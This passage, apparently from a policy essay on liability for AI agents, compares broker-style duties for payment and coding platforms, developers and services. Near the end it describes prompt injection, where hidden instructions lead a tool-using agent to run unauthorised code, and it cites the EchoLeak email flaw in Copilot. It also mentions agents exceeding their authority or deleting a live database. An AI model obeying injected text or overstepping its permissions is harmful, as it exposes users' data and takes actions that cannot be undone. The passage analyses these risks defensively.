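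A duty to police agents could also give services an excuse to exclude them. For example, a travel website might cite security when it blocks an agent that compares its prices with a rival's. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that services must prevent fraud and keep their systems stable, but argues that their restrictions should be proportionate. It points out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also stand between a user and a website. It asks the courts only to make services be more explicit about how they handle agents.

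*Delegation Rights* (2026) goes further, proposing to certify agents and hold services responsible if they arbitrarily exclude certified agents or disguise favouritism towards their own products as security. A service that rejected an agent would have to give technical reasons and log them.

### Making the developer responsible

Joe Hall (2026), a lawyer at Davis Polk, expects the important question to become which system produced an outcome and who put it on the market. The answer could be the company that trained the model. If a model sometimes treats "sell half" as "sell everything", the developer could fix the error once instead of a thousand platforms each building a check for it. The fix would also reach self-hosted agents whose owners installed it. There are far fewer leading developers than platforms, and many of those developers can afford to pay for harm.

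The developer is less useful against mistakes that depend on the customer's circumstances. It does not know that a shop needs only ten crates, and an order for ten thousand might be right for a supermarket chain. It also cannot switch off an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that stricter standards for developers might discourage large developers from building specialised agents, even though these could be safer. Agency law expects more of specialists, so applying it to AI would hold a specialised legal or medical agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work.

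The paper considers liability for everyone who designs, deploys or supervises agents. *Delegation Rights* is more precise and would assign responsibility for each risk to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control it. The agent's provider would be responsible if the agent exceeds its authority, continues after the user withdraws permission, or ignores rate limits, and if the provider fails to keep logs. Those duties are close to a broker's. Users would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings.

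When several parties divide the work, each may assume another is doing it. *Multiple Gatekeepers* finds gaps of this kind in US securities law, where several professional firms may each see part of a fraudulent deal, and suggests making those firms cooperate. The Market Access Rule takes a simpler approach and leaves one firm responsible even when another performs some of the checks. This is probably the part of the broker model most worth keeping if developers and services also take on duties.

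### A payment platform and a coding platform

How well the broker model works for other agent platforms depends on what the platform does. A payment platform might let the agents of 20,000 small shops pay suppliers. It would have a payments licence, pay each supplier immediately, and collect the money from the shop at the end of the week. Another platform might run agents that write and change software for 500 companies, with each company deciding when to deploy the new code.

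| Question | Payment platform | Coding platform |
|---|---|---|
| Can users avoid it? | Only by using another payment firm, which probably needs a licence too | Easily, with an open-weight model and free software |
| Does it have a licence to lose? | Yes | Usually not |
| Does it bear losses? | Yes, if a shop cannot repay it | Few, apart from customers who leave |
| Can it see and judge an action? | It sees the amount and the recipient, but may not know the reason | It sees each command, but may not know the effect |
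| Can it measure harm in advance? | Mostly, in money | Only in part, such as computing costs |

The payment platform closely resembles a broker. It could set a credit limit for each shop, reject duplicate payments, and stop one agent or all of them. A fraudulent invoice for a normal amount would still pass those checks, so the platform might also hold the first payment to any new supplier for a day. The main danger is that it would drop lawful shops that looked risky. The licence requirement makes the platform hard to avoid, but it also limits shops' choice, so those shops could not easily go elsewhere if the other payment firms dropped them too.

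The coding platform meets far fewer of the conditions. Its agent might use the same command to delete a test database, which is harmless, or the live one, which could close the customer's business for a week. A limit of one deletion a day would apply equally to both deletions.

An outsider can also turn a coding agent against its user. Qi and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The attack may only make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code or take actions that nobody can undo. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Copilot could have exposed the data without doing anything unusually large or fast, so numerical limits like those that protect stock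 markets would have been little help.

Qi and colleagues' safeguards include giving agents only the permissions they need, restricting their access to passwords and other credentials, and running them in isolated environments. A coding platform could reasonably have a duty to do these things, record each agent's commands, and stop an agent on request. Making the platform responsible for every line of code would be much harder to justify.

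The better time to judge the code is when the company releases it. The company can require a person or a separate testing system to approve each release, and this check would also cover code from an agent on an employee's laptop. If the coding platform could itself release code to the company's live systems, it would control the release too, and its position would be much more like a broker's.
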